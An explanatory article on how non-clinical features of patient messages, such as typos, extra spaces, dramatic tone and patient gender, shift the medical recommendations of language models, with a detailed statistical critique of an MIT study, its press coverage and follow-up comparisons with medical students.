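# How typos, tone, stated identity and question format change the medical advice of language models

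## How a patient's message becomes advice, and how the effect of wording is tested

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people now ask them medical questions, and clinics use them to draft notes and sort patient messages by urgency. Their advice can depend on more than the medical facts in a message. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that typing errors, extra spaces and dramatic language made four models more likely to tell patients to care for themselves at home, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how a model produces an answer and how much its answers vary when the message stays the same.

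### From message to answer

Before a language model processes a message, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. These are mostly common words, along with fragments that can be combined into rarer ones. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the values that represent the token in all later calculations. A misspelling seldom has its own token, so the tokenizer builds it from pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Sometimes the fragments are words with their own meanings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example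 of "youneg", a typo for "young", which splits into "you" and "neg".

The model then has to recover the intended word from its surroundings. It usually can, but typos still reduce accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on easy questions, such as the capital of France. Typos in the English questions removed about 15% of the models' original accuracy on average. The model whose tokenizer works byte by byte, roughly one token per letter, lost 17%, so broken-up words cannot fully explain the loss. All fourteen models are much smaller than commercial chatbots, for which the size of the loss is probably different.

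The model uses the tokens to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After a message about chest pain and the opening words "You should", the token "see" might get 60% and "rest" 25%, with thousands of others sharing the remainder (the figures are invented). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Every character of the message affects the probabilities, so even a trivial edit can shift them a little. Because the draw is random, the same message can also get different answers. In this example, drawing "see" would lead towards a recommendation to make an appointment, while drawing "rest" probably would not.

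Developers can make the choice of each token less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make answers repeatable. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this by running clinical cases five times at temperature 0. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer made identical decisions every time. A model they accessed through a commercial service gave different decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons. This is probably because such a service processes many requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences in rounding shift the probabilities slightly.

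### What counts as non-clinical

A non-clinical feature is anything in a message that should not change the right medical advice, such as spelling, tone, layout or an irrelevant detail. *What influences the clinical decision-making of dentists?* makes a similar distinction for human clinicians. It defines clinical factors as the patient's disease, symptoms, history and future risk, and non-clinical factors as influences on the clinician that do not relate only to the patient's state of health.

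The way a person writes can be a symptom. A sense of impending doom can accompany a severe allergic reaction, according to the review *Anaphylaxis*, so a researcher who makes a message about hives sound more frightened may have added medical information to it. Garbled text can be a sign of a stroke. *Aphasic Dystextia as Presenting Feature of Ischemic Stroke in a Pediatric Patient* (Lakhotia, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2016) describes a 17-year-old who woke with a clumsy right hand and could not form coherent sentences. When her mother asked her to text instead, her reply included the words "couldn't drive right it's something is wrong is", and a scan showed a stroke. Her phone's autocorrection was on, so the spelling was fine, but the grammar was badly broken. The scattered typos that researchers insert look different from this, but there is no sharp boundary between the two.

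Sex is harder still, because changing a patient's gender is a non-clinical edit only where sex has no bearing on the complaint. Cardiologists estimate the chance of narrowed heart arteries before they order any test, and the formula in the 2024 European guideline combines age, sex, symptoms and risk factors, as Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues (2026) explain in *Great debate*. *New Risk Factor-Weighted Clinical Likelihood (RF-CL) in Diagnosis of Chronic Coronary Syndrome* (Nurutdinov, Akselrod and colleagues, 2026) applied that formula to 222 patients in Moscow. The median estimate was 17% for the men and 6% for the women, although the two groups were of similar age and had typical angina (chest pain on exertion) about equally often. More of the men smoked, so sex accounts for only part of the gap. Still, the formula classes anything above 15% as a moderate likelihood, and at 5% or below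 doctors may put off further tests. A model that advises a man and a woman differently about the same chest pain could therefore be following good practice. The review *Redesigning medicine* reports differences beyond heart disease, with autoimmune diseases mainly affecting women and most cancers more common in men.

One safeguard is to show both versions to physicians. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), the physicians' majority verdict changed in 9.6% to 23.0% of cases after gender edits and in 9.4% to 26.5% after tone edits. Some of those changes may reflect the physicians' own inconsistency, since a doctor can judge the same case differently on different days. Where the physicians' verdict changed, a change in the model's answer is not clearly an error, so the study includes a separate comparison of the cases where the verdict stayed the same.

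### The basic test, and what to subtract

To test the effect of wording, researchers keep the clinical facts fixed, edit one non-clinical feature and compare the answers. The original case is the baseline, and the altered copy is the edited version. A flip is a change in the recommendation between the two. A flip towards less care, for example from "see a doctor" to "manage at home", is called reduced care.

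A raw count of flips overstates the effect of the edit, because some answers would have changed anyway. This run-to-run variation can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave sixteen vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) to a model ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as hospital admission. Pairs of runs disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for transfer to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had received no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Most of the disagreement came from a minority of contested decisions, and 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same way in all ten runs. A study full of borderline patients will therefore record many more chance flips than one full of obvious emergencies, so the rate from one study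 is a poor estimate of the rate in another. Consistency is lower on a finer measure, a numerical score for each output. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that when a system reviewed the medication of patients in Britain's National Health Service ten times on identical records, only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent output.

The researcher also needs to measure how often the answers disagree when the wording stays the same. Suppose she sends each of 100 patient messages twice, unchanged, and the two answers disagree for 10 of them. She then compares answers to the original messages with answers to versions full of typos, and they disagree for 17. Random variation between runs accounts for about 10 of those disagreements, which leaves 7 percentage points attributable to the typos. With only 100 messages, a gap of 7 could still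 be due to chance, so she would want more messages or more runs of each.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to an identical question about a treatment reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. Agreement was 72.0% when one question leaned towards a favourable answer and the other towards an unfavourable one. The answers to the differently worded questions therefore disagreed about 28% of the time, but answers to the identical question already disagreed about 24% of the time. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves about 4 percentage points of disagreement due to the wording.

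The 7 points in the example are not 7 patients, however. Bellibatlu and colleagues work out what they are for a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the probability that the model recommends a doctor's visit for the baseline, and q the probability for the edited version. The chance that one run of each disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The square bracket contains the rates at which two runs of the baseline disagree and two runs of the edited version disagree. The remaining term is the square of the shift in probability. Seven extra points in the flip rate could therefore mean that the edit reversed the answer outright on 7 of every 100 messages, or that it moved the probability by one half on 28 of every 100, since 28 × 0.5² = 7. Small shifts add little to the flip rate, and a change of 10 percentage points in the probability adds only one point.

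The formula also requires run-to-run variation for both versions. If a message gets "see a doctor" in 70% of runs, two runs of it disagree 42% of the time. If an edit raises the 70% to 100%, the original and edited versions disagree only 30% of the time. A researcher who had measured run-to-run variation only for the original would see fewer flips than chance predicts, even though the edit had a considerable effect. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that wording does not matter.

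The direction of the flips is often more informative than their number. If the edit has no effect, a flip is equally likely to be towards more care or less. Suppose 14 of the 17 flips in the example were towards less care and 3 were towards more. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 80 attempts. This test needs only one run per version, but it will miss an edit that pushes equal numbers of patients towards and away from care.

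Many researchers also take the majority answer from several runs. In an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, voting over five runs removed 39% of the run-to-run variation. But voting can also hide a shift in the model's answers. If the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the majority answer almost never changes.

Subtracting run-to-run variation shows whether an edit changed the answers, but not whether the feature of interest caused the change, because replacing "he" with "she" also changes the tokens, as any rewording would. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 exam vignettes. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not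 statistically significant. In another experiment, with 100 cases and two Llama models, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect beyond run-to-run variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not distinguishable from that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high.

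The extent of the rewording also matters. On the question of whether a patient could manage at home, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%, so a fair comparison has to match the size of the edit. Anyone investigating gender bias needs the paraphrase test, but it is less reassuring for patients, because advice that changes with any rewording is no more dependable than advice that changes with gender.

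### Flips and accuracy

A flip rate doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse. Suppose an edit flips 8 of 100 recommendations, all from "see a doctor" to "manage at home". If four of those patients needed a visit and four didn't, the edit creates four errors and corrects four. Accuracy stays the same, but four people who should see a doctor are now advised to stay at home. An accuracy score counts a missed visit and a needless visit as one error each, but Abinitha Gourabathina, who led the MIT experiment, told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit does much more harm than recommending a needless one.

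With multiple-choice questions, a flip can also go from one wrong option to another, which again doesn't change the score. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives an example from two small models, averaged over three sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of edit. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, because more of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips started from a correct answer. In both models, more than half of the flips were not reflected in the net change in accuracy.

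### Patient messages and exam questions

Some experiments on wording give the model open-ended patient messages, real or imitated, and ask for a recommendation. For each message, the MIT team asked whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a resource such as a lab test. This method is close to what patients write and to the decision that affects them, and it can show directly when a change in wording leads the model to recommend less care. But there is no answer key, so the standard is the judgement of clinicians, who do not always agree. The edits are also often artificial (a language model wrote the altered copies at MIT), and a forced yes or no is narrower than a chatbot's usual paragraph, which might advise rest and then add when to seek help.

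Other experiments use exam questions, most often from MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues compiled from medical licensing exams. Its English questions follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient's age, sex, complaint and test results in a paragraph, then asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, with one correct option among several. Because the questions come with an answer key, researchers can grade thousands of edited versions automatically. They can also change the answer options to test whether a model was choosing by a familiar pattern.

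Language models do well on MedQA, but the exam removes most of what makes a patient's message difficult. Someone with medical training has already selected the relevant facts and put them in clinical language, and the correct answer is among the options listed. Yun and colleagues argue that such benchmarks reveal little about how safely a model will respond to real patients, and they cite a 2026 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which performance declined once members of the public were using the models. It is also hard to tell what a changed answer on MedQA would mean for a patient. Two diagnoses may both call for a trip to the emergency department, or one may call for it and the other for a week's rest, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

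## Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

In June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues presented *The Medium is the Message*, an MIT experiment on typing errors and dramatic language, at a conference in Athens. According to MIT News, Gourabathina had first swapped the gender cues in patient notes and was surprised to find that formatting errors such as extra spaces also changed the models' answers. The team then built a larger test with nine kinds of edit. The study's figures show that the edits changed the advice more often than run-to-run variation alone would. They do not support what the press mostly reported, that typos make a chatbot 7 to 9% more likely to tell a patient to stay at home.

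### The messages and the edits

The messages came from two collections. OncQA consists of 100 invented cancer patients, whose records GPT-4 wrote, each with a question from the patient. The other, r/AskaDocs, has 175 posts from a Reddit forum where people put health questions to doctors. The researchers removed cases that concern only one sex, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, which left 61 OncQA cases and 147 posts. (That makes 208, though the paper also gives a total of 225.)

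OncQA cases are short and orderly compared with the forum posts. In one OncQA case, a 51-year-old woman on immunotherapy for melanoma has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether it is a side effect. In one forum post, a 21-year-old woman whose parents do not take her seriously writes several hundred words about a first seizure and then a migraine.

A short program made five of the nine edits. It turned full stops into exclamation marks, put the text into lower case, put it into capitals, inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or inserted up to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, made the other four by rewriting the text. It swapped the patient's gender, removed the signs of gender, added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" (the uncertain version), or added exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow"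 and "really" (the colourful version).

The edits represent six groups of patients. The gender edits represent women, and people who are non-binary or use gender-neutral pronouns. Uncertain language represents patients with health anxiety, and colourful language represents patients with a dramatic disposition. Typos and extra spaces represent people with limited English and people who are less comfortable with technology.

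That last link is weak because the program's typos, such as "pastV feWw days" and "somekthing" in the message about the rash, don't closely resemble the errors people usually make. Someone writing in a second language is more likely to pick the wrong word or tense, and someone typing on a phone tends to hit a neighbouring key. The error rate is also high. The average forum post has 175 words, or roughly 900 characters, and the program altered about 27 letters in it, enough to damage one word in seven.

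The rewritten versions can alter a message's meaning. The uncertain version of the rash message begins "I think I've developed a rash", which is slightly different from telling the doctor she has one. When Llama-3-8B swapped the gender in the post about the seizure, it also changed the patient's boyfriend to a girlfriend, and the nurse practitioner who dismissed her symptoms from a woman to a man. Colourful language added the most words of the nine edits, lengthening the average post to 193 words, so any extra effect it has could come partly from the amount of rewording. The filter for sex-specific conditions did not remove complaints such as heart symptoms, where a doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex.

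### From a written reply to a yes or no

Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, the smaller Llama-3-8B, and Palmyra-Med, which was tuned for medicine. GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med date from 2023 and the two Llama models from 2024, and none of them is a reasoning model. When the Financial Times covered this and similar studies, OpenAI replied that many of them had evaluated an older version of GPT-4 and that accuracy had improved since, according to a reprint of the article in The Irish Times, *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* (2025). Futurism reported that Paul Hager of the Technical University of Munich, who was not involved in the study, thought reasoning models were addressing the problem "to some degree". The numbers below therefore describe those four models, and a current chatbot might do better or fail in other ways.

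The researchers prompted each model to act as a primary care physician, or as an oncologist for the OncQA cases. They asked it whether the information was sufficient, and told it either to recommend treatment or to state what else it needed. Each model answered each version three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from every reply, about whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, and get a resource. The models wrote ordinary replies, although MIT News describes the researchers as asking them these three questions directly. Ordinary replies are closer to real use, but the results then depend on how accurately Llama-3-8B extracted the decisions.

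Llama-3-8B rewrote the text for four of the nine edits, was one of the four models under test, and labelled all the answers. Random labelling mistakes would do little harm, because they would also appear when the researchers compared the baseline with itself. Systematic mistakes would do more harm. For example, if models answer an excited message with more reassurance, Llama-3-8B might mislabel the reassurance as advice to stay at home. The researchers checked the labels by hand and judged them accurate, but they published no error rate.

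The question about managing at home is probably the hardest to label. A reply that suggests rest and fluids, and a call to the clinic if a fever develops, is not clearly a yes or a no. The four models also agreed least on this question and most on the one about resources. The study's largest effects were on the question about managing at home.

### Three ways to count a change

For each case i, let bᵢ be the advice for the baseline, eᵢ the advice for the edited version, and vᵢ a clinician's advice, where the researchers had one. Each is either "care" or "home". On the questions about visits and resources, "care" means yes. On the question about managing at home, it means no. There are n cases, of which m have a clinician's advice, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The study's three measures are then:

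Treatment shift rate = (1/n) Σ 1[bᵢ ≠ eᵢ]

Reduced care rate = (1/n) Σ 1[bᵢ = care and eᵢ = home]

Reduced care error rate = (1/m) Σ 1[bᵢ = care and eᵢ = home and vᵢ = care]

Take ten invented patients, five of whom have a clinician's verdict:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | care | care | care | home | care | care | home | home | care | care |
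| Baseline, sent again | care | care | care | home | home | care | home | home | care | care |
| With typos | home | home | home | care | care | care | home | home | care | care |
| Clinician | care | home | – | – | – | care | home | home | – | – |

The typos changed the advice for patients 1 to 4, so the treatment shift rate is 40%. The advice for patients 1, 2 and 3 shifted towards less care, so the reduced care rate is 30%. Of the five patients with a verdict, only patient 1 lost care that the clinician thought necessary, so the reduced care error rate is 20%.

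Sending the baseline a second time changed only patient 5's advice, from care to home, so the corresponding rates are 10%, 10% and 0%. The study reports the difference between the two sets of rates, which here would be 30, 20 and 20 percentage points.

In the example, typos changed 40% of the answers, but advice to stay at home rose by only 20 points, from 3 patients to 5. The two figures differ because the shift rate counts changes in both directions. Accuracy stayed at four out of five because the typos made the advice wrong for patient 1 and right for patient 2. Both points matter for the real results.

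### What the edits changed

The table shows results for two of the three questions, averaged over the four models and both collections. The figures are percentage points above what the researchers got by resampling the baseline, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Edit | Home: any change | Home: less care | Home: less care, wrongly | Visit: any change | Visit: less care | Visit: less care, wrongly |
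|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 1.73 | 4.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Colourful | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.77 | 3.64 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 1.65 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 (n.s.) | 1.79 | 3.14 | 1.90 | 1.08 (n.s.) |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 0.94 | 3.95 | 2.40 |
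| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 | 1.32 | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| Capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 2.08 | 2.80 | 1.28 |
| Average in the paper | 7.31 | 4.55 | 4.12 | 2.76 | 3.79 | 2.73 |

When the question was whether to manage at home, every edit changed the advice more often than resampling did, by an average of 7.31 points. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.93 points, and the effect of typos was 7.01. On the same question, the edits increased the rate of reduced care by an average of 4.55 points and the rate of wrongly reduced care by 4.12. The paper's three averages differ from the plain means of the nine rows in its table, which are 7.72, 3.84 and 3.55.

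Including the question about resources, the study has 81 combinations of edit, measure and question, and 71 were significant. Eight of the ten exceptions concern resources. On that question, extra spaces did not significantly change the advice. Reduced care did not rise significantly after gender removal, uncertain language, exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and wrongly reduced care did not rise significantly after uncertain language or typos. The other two exceptions are both for typos, on reduced care for the question about managing at home and on wrongly reduced care for the question about visits. Typos, the edit in most of the headlines, account for four of the ten exceptions.

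Three results the paper marks as significant have a margin of error slightly larger than the estimate, such as 1.09 ± 1.12 for reduced resources after colourful language. These effects are small and near the threshold, and they do not change the overall finding. The researchers used a threshold of 0.0056. If the edits had no effect, running all 81 tests would produce on average about one false positive every two runs, so chance does not explain the 71 significant results.

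The five mechanical edits changed the advice on managing at home by 5 to 7 points. Llama-3-8B was not used to make these edits, so its rewriting cannot explain the changes, which also answers one objection to the design.

The researchers repeated the test at temperature 0 as a check, but the result is hard to use because the paper's text and table disagree, and neither reading matches the main experiment. In the text, they assume that baseline answers never vary at that setting and report that the edits flipped 24% of recommendations on average. The table lists 24% as the rate for the baseline itself, and between 24.0% and 32.5% for the edited versions. If 24% is the baseline rate, six of the nine edits, including colourful language, added 1.5 percentage points or less on every question. If the baseline rate is zero, every edit flipped about a quarter of the answers or more, whether it changed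 a few full stops or every letter.

The figures for wrongly reduced care are based on fewer patients. The researchers had clinicians' advice for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the forum posts, or roughly 137 patients, so 4.12 points corresponds to five or six patients in an average run. The figures for all reductions have a different denominator, so dividing 4.12 by 4.55 does not give the share of reductions that were wrong. For typos, the figure for wrong reductions is even higher than the figure for all reductions, at 1.79 against 0.96.

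Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the edits must have corrected about as many labelled answers as they made wrong, as in the invented example. Gourabathina and colleagues take this as a sign that overall accuracy is a poor measure of harm. That is fair, but the result also means that the edited messages did not get worse advice on average.

### Which way the advice moved

Every change in the table is towards either more care or less, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the changes towards more care. For typos, that is 7.01 − 0.96 = 6.05 points. Taken at face value, typos moved more patients from "manage at home" to "seek care" than the other way round. The margins of error are wide (± 3.18 on the first figure and ± 2.64 on the second), so the true balance could be even. But the table gives no evidence that typos made the models advise more people to stay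 at home.

The same holds for the nine edits together. Their plain mean of 7.72 points splits into 3.84 towards home and 3.88 towards care, so there is almost no net movement. Some individual edits did shift advice more in one direction. Lower case moved it mostly towards home (5.16 of 5.97 points), and uncertain language mostly towards care (6.77 of 9.78). This calculation takes reduced care as a share of all cases. If the researchers counted it only among patients whom the model had first advised to seek care, the movement towards home would be even smaller.

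One possible explanation is that the edits made this advice more erratic rather than less cautious. The study subtracted the baseline's run-to-run variation, but not that of the edited versions. Suppose a model tells one patient to seek care in 90% of runs and another in 10%, and an edit changes these figures to 70% and 30%. Flips would increase equally in both directions, and the average advice would stay the same. The researchers drew three answers to every edited version, so their data could show whether this happened.

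The study's evidence that edits reduce recommended care is in the advice about visits. Averaged over the nine edits, reduced care rose by 3.27 points while changes of any kind rose by only 2.40, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer than under resampling. This is what a push in one direction would produce. The net loss is about 4 recommendations to visit per 100 patients. Extra spaces had the largest net effect, at about 7 per 100, and typos the smallest, at less than 1.

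Most press accounts misreport this. MIT News reported "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine edits. The figure comes from the shift rate, which counts changes in both directions, and only three of the nine edits fall between 7 and 9 points. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* and Landymore's *AI Does Something Subtly Bizarre If You Make Typos* both repeated the figure as a greater likelihood of recommending self-management. The Irish Times applied it specifically to typos, and HealthDay (2025) made the same claim about typos without the percentage. Futurism wrote that "a single typo" was enough to have this effect, although the program had put typos in about one word in seven.

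The paper's wording makes this mistake easy. It introduces the 7 to 9% as a shift "for self-management suggestions", and it describes the 4.55 points of reduced care as an increase in suggesting self-management, without subtracting the flips in the other direction. The abstract describes lost accuracy "in ways that reduce care allocation to patients". Yet in the discussion, Gourabathina and colleagues attribute their results to general brittleness, "rather than consistent or directional effects of specific perturbations", and write that they do not claim any given change will reliably occur. For self-management, the discussion's description fits the numbers better. The team's follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, is a further reason not to expect a fixed direction, because the models in it recommended too much care rather than too little, and more so after edits.

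### Women, men and guessed gender

The researchers next compared female and male patients. On visits, women did worse on all three measures after most edits. Their advice changed more often, they lost more recommendations to see a clinician, and they lost more of the ones that a clinician had thought necessary. On managing at home, men's advice was the less stable, even without any edit, but the models switched a larger share of women to staying at home, and did so wrongly more often. The paper shows most of these gaps only in charts. The one it puts a number on follows the insertion of extra spaces, after which the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. (Medical Economics gives it as "more than 5%".)

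Each edit keeps a patient's complaint fixed, but the women and men in this comparison are different people with different complaints. If the women's messages included more borderline cases, women would lose more care after any edit, even from a model that ignored gender. The sample is also small. If the roughly 137 patients with a clinician's verdict were split evenly by sex, 7% of the women would be about five people.

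A cleaner test would present the same message once as a woman's and once as a man's, then add the extra spaces to both. The table's gender-swap row doesn't provide this comparison because it pools women changed to men with men changed to women. If a model recommended more care for men, the swap would increase care for the first group and reduce it for the second, and the pooled figure would not show which group received less. Some of the swap's effect may also come from rewording alone, since Yang and colleagues found that swapping gender changed barely more answers than paraphrasing a sentence did.

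The team also tested whether the gender a model infers for a patient affects its advice. They had Llama-3-8B remove the gender markers from each case, asked every model to guess the patient's gender, and compared the patients guessed to be male with those guessed to be female. The gaps were similar to those between actual women and men. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told the Boston Globe that "the model reduced care more in the patients it thought were female", as Futurism reported.

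After the researchers had cut every reference to gender, none of the four models identified patients' gender much better than chance, although Futurism reported that the models could correctly identify women. The best, Llama-3-8B, was right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med guessed "male" too often. The patients whom a model took for women were therefore only slightly more likely than the others to be women. Their messages shared some other feature that led the model to that guess.

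The gap between the groups could come from differences in how ill the patients are. Among the OncQA patients whom GPT-4 took for women, it advised none to take urgent action such as going to an emergency department. If a model tends to guess that patients with milder complaints are women, its "female" group will include more borderline cases between staying home and visiting a clinic, and any edit will change the advice for more of them. Severity would then explain both the gap and the guess about gender. Alternatively, the model may treat a complaint as milder because it has assumed the patient is a woman. Comparing the groups cannot distinguish between these explanations.

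In a small test outside medicine, the researchers gave the models 1,000 short biographies and asked for each person's profession. Accuracy did not differ significantly between actual women and men, but it did differ between people guessed to be women and those guessed to be men, even in the unedited texts. Such gaps arise easily because a guess about gender reflects the rest of the text, so groups formed by guessing will often differ in other ways too.

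### Diagnosing exam cases, with and without conversation

The last experiment tested diagnosis instead of advice. The researchers started with 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 from MedQA and the rest from dermatology, and kept 1,333 after removing sex-specific conditions. The method comes from CRAFT-MD, an evaluation framework in which one AI agent plays the patient and another the doctor. In the four settings, the model either read the whole vignette, asked the patient one question, asked as many questions as it wanted, or read a summary of the patient's replies from a longer conversation. It then named a single diagnosis without seeing any options, and GPT-4 helped to compare the diagnosis with the answer key. The researchers used seven of the nine edits, leaving out uncertain and colourful language because clinicians, not patients, had written the vignettes.

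Accuracy fell in all 28 combinations of edit and setting, by between 5.2 and 9.1 points:

| Edit | Whole vignette | One question | Many questions | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.4 | −7.6 |
| Gender removed | −8.5 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −7.6 |
| Exclamation marks | −5.2 | −5.8 | −7.6 | −6.4 |
| Typos | −7.0 | −7.3 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Extra spaces | −8.7 | −6.7 | −9.1 | −7.8 |
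| Lower case | −7.7 | −6.3 | −7.2 | −6.6 |
| Capitals | −8.0 | −6.9 | −8.0 | −7.0 |

Accuracy fell just as far when the model read the whole vignette as it did in conversation, so the table does not support the conclusion, in both the paper and MIT News, that the problem gets worse in conversation. The change of task, from triage advice to an exact diagnosis, better explains why overall accuracy fell here but held steady with the patient messages.

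The fall is between 6.3 and 8.0 points in 23 of the 28 combinations, which is strange because the edits differ so much in size. Swapping the gender alters a few words, while putting a vignette into capitals changes almost every token. If the altered text itself were causing the fall, larger edits should cause larger falls.

The conversations make it stranger. There the patient is GPT-4, under instructions to answer each question in a single sentence of everyday language. It would presumably drop the odd spellings and capitals as it restated the case, so that the doctor would read clean text. Yet capitals cost 8.0 points in the long conversation and 8.0 points when the model read them directly, and typos cost 6.5 and 7.0. (The paper also states that GPT-4 played the doctor, while reporting results for four models, which leaves the role of the other three unclear.)

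Familiarity with the exam could explain part of this. MedQA is public, and a model that saw its questions in training may do best on the exact wording, which any edit changes. This explanation applies only to the whole vignettes, because in the conversations GPT-4 rewords the case even at baseline. The baseline runs may also have differed from the edited runs in some way unrelated to the edits, such as how the researchers prepared the text or when they ran the models. Such a difference would lower every row by a similar amount.

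Running the baseline a second time would have helped to tell these apart, but the researchers do not appear to have done so for this experiment. They report 41,600 answers per model, which is exactly one answer for each of 1,300 cases in eight versions and four settings, with none left over for a second baseline run. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because run-to-run variation changes individual answers without lowering the expected score. Over 1,300 cases, the scores of two identical runs would typically differ by less than 2 points.

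A second baseline run could show whether the edits caused the 7-point drop in accuracy. The researchers would put the unedited vignettes through every step that the edited ones went through. If accuracy stayed level, the edits would be the cause of the original drop, but if it fell by 7 points again, they would not.

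## Doctors and models judging the same reworded cases

Doctors also respond to more than the medical facts. In the title of a 2010 review that Yun and colleagues cite, Fadi Hajjaj and colleagues call non-clinical influences on doctors' decisions "a major challenge to evidence-based practice". A model that changes its advice with the wording may be no worse than a doctor. And if doctors also change their advice, the new wording may have changed medically relevant information. The MIT team gave edited cases to models and to people, who were medical students in a 2025 study and physicians in a 2026 study. Both times the researchers concluded that models are more sensitive than people to a patient's gender and tone. The student data don't support that conclusion, and the physician data support it only for some models.

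### Medical students and 800 texts

For the first comparison, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, took 200 cases: 50 of the invented cancer patients from OncQA, 50 Reddit posts and 100 exam vignettes. Llama-3-8B gave each patient message the same four kinds of gender and tone edit as in the team's typo experiment. GPT-4 turned each vignette into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and then into a summary of the patient's answers. Together with the originals, that makes 800 texts. (One caption in the paper calls all 800 "baseline contexts", but only 200 are.)

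The readers were 36 American medical students aged 24 to 29, almost a third of them in their first two years, although the paper calls them clinicians. Three students read each text and gave 7,200 answers in total to that experiment's three questions, on managing at home, visits and resources. Four models from the same families as before answered each question three times, giving another 28,800 answers. This time the researchers told the models to reply only yes or no.

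Students and models disagreed widely on the unedited cases. The models almost always recommended a test or referral and almost never recommended managing at home. The students recommended home management more often, by a margin of about 37%.

Such one-sided answers make stability hard to compare. The researchers used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the baseline reveals about the answer to the edited version:

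MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here a is the baseline answer, b is the answer after the edit, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. If a model answers "no" to managing at home for all 100 patients, both before and after an edit, its advice is perfectly stable. Yet its mutual information is zero, the lowest possible score, because answers that never vary carry no information. A student who says "yes" to half the patients and changes one answer in five after the edit scores 0.19, and so looks more stable than the model. The researchers chose the measure because the models' answers were so lopsided, but lopsided answers are what make it misleading. Their finding that gender and tone affect models more than people depends on this measure, and they counted flips directly only for the conversations and summaries.

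Another of their tables suggests that colourful wording changed the students' answers a great deal. On the cancer cases, the students' majority answer about home management matched the models' majority answer 38% of the time at baseline and 94% of the time after the colourful edit. On the Reddit posts, agreement rose from 54% to 84%. Since the models were already answering "no" for nearly every patient, most of the change must have come from the students, who became much less willing to leave patients at home.

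They may have been right to do so. In one original message, a woman on chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out when she got up, and asks if she can do anything to feel better. The colourful version adds that she is "seriously worried" about her health and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. When it wrote the colourful versions, Llama-3-8B added about 50 words to the average cancer case, and some of them would matter to a doctor.

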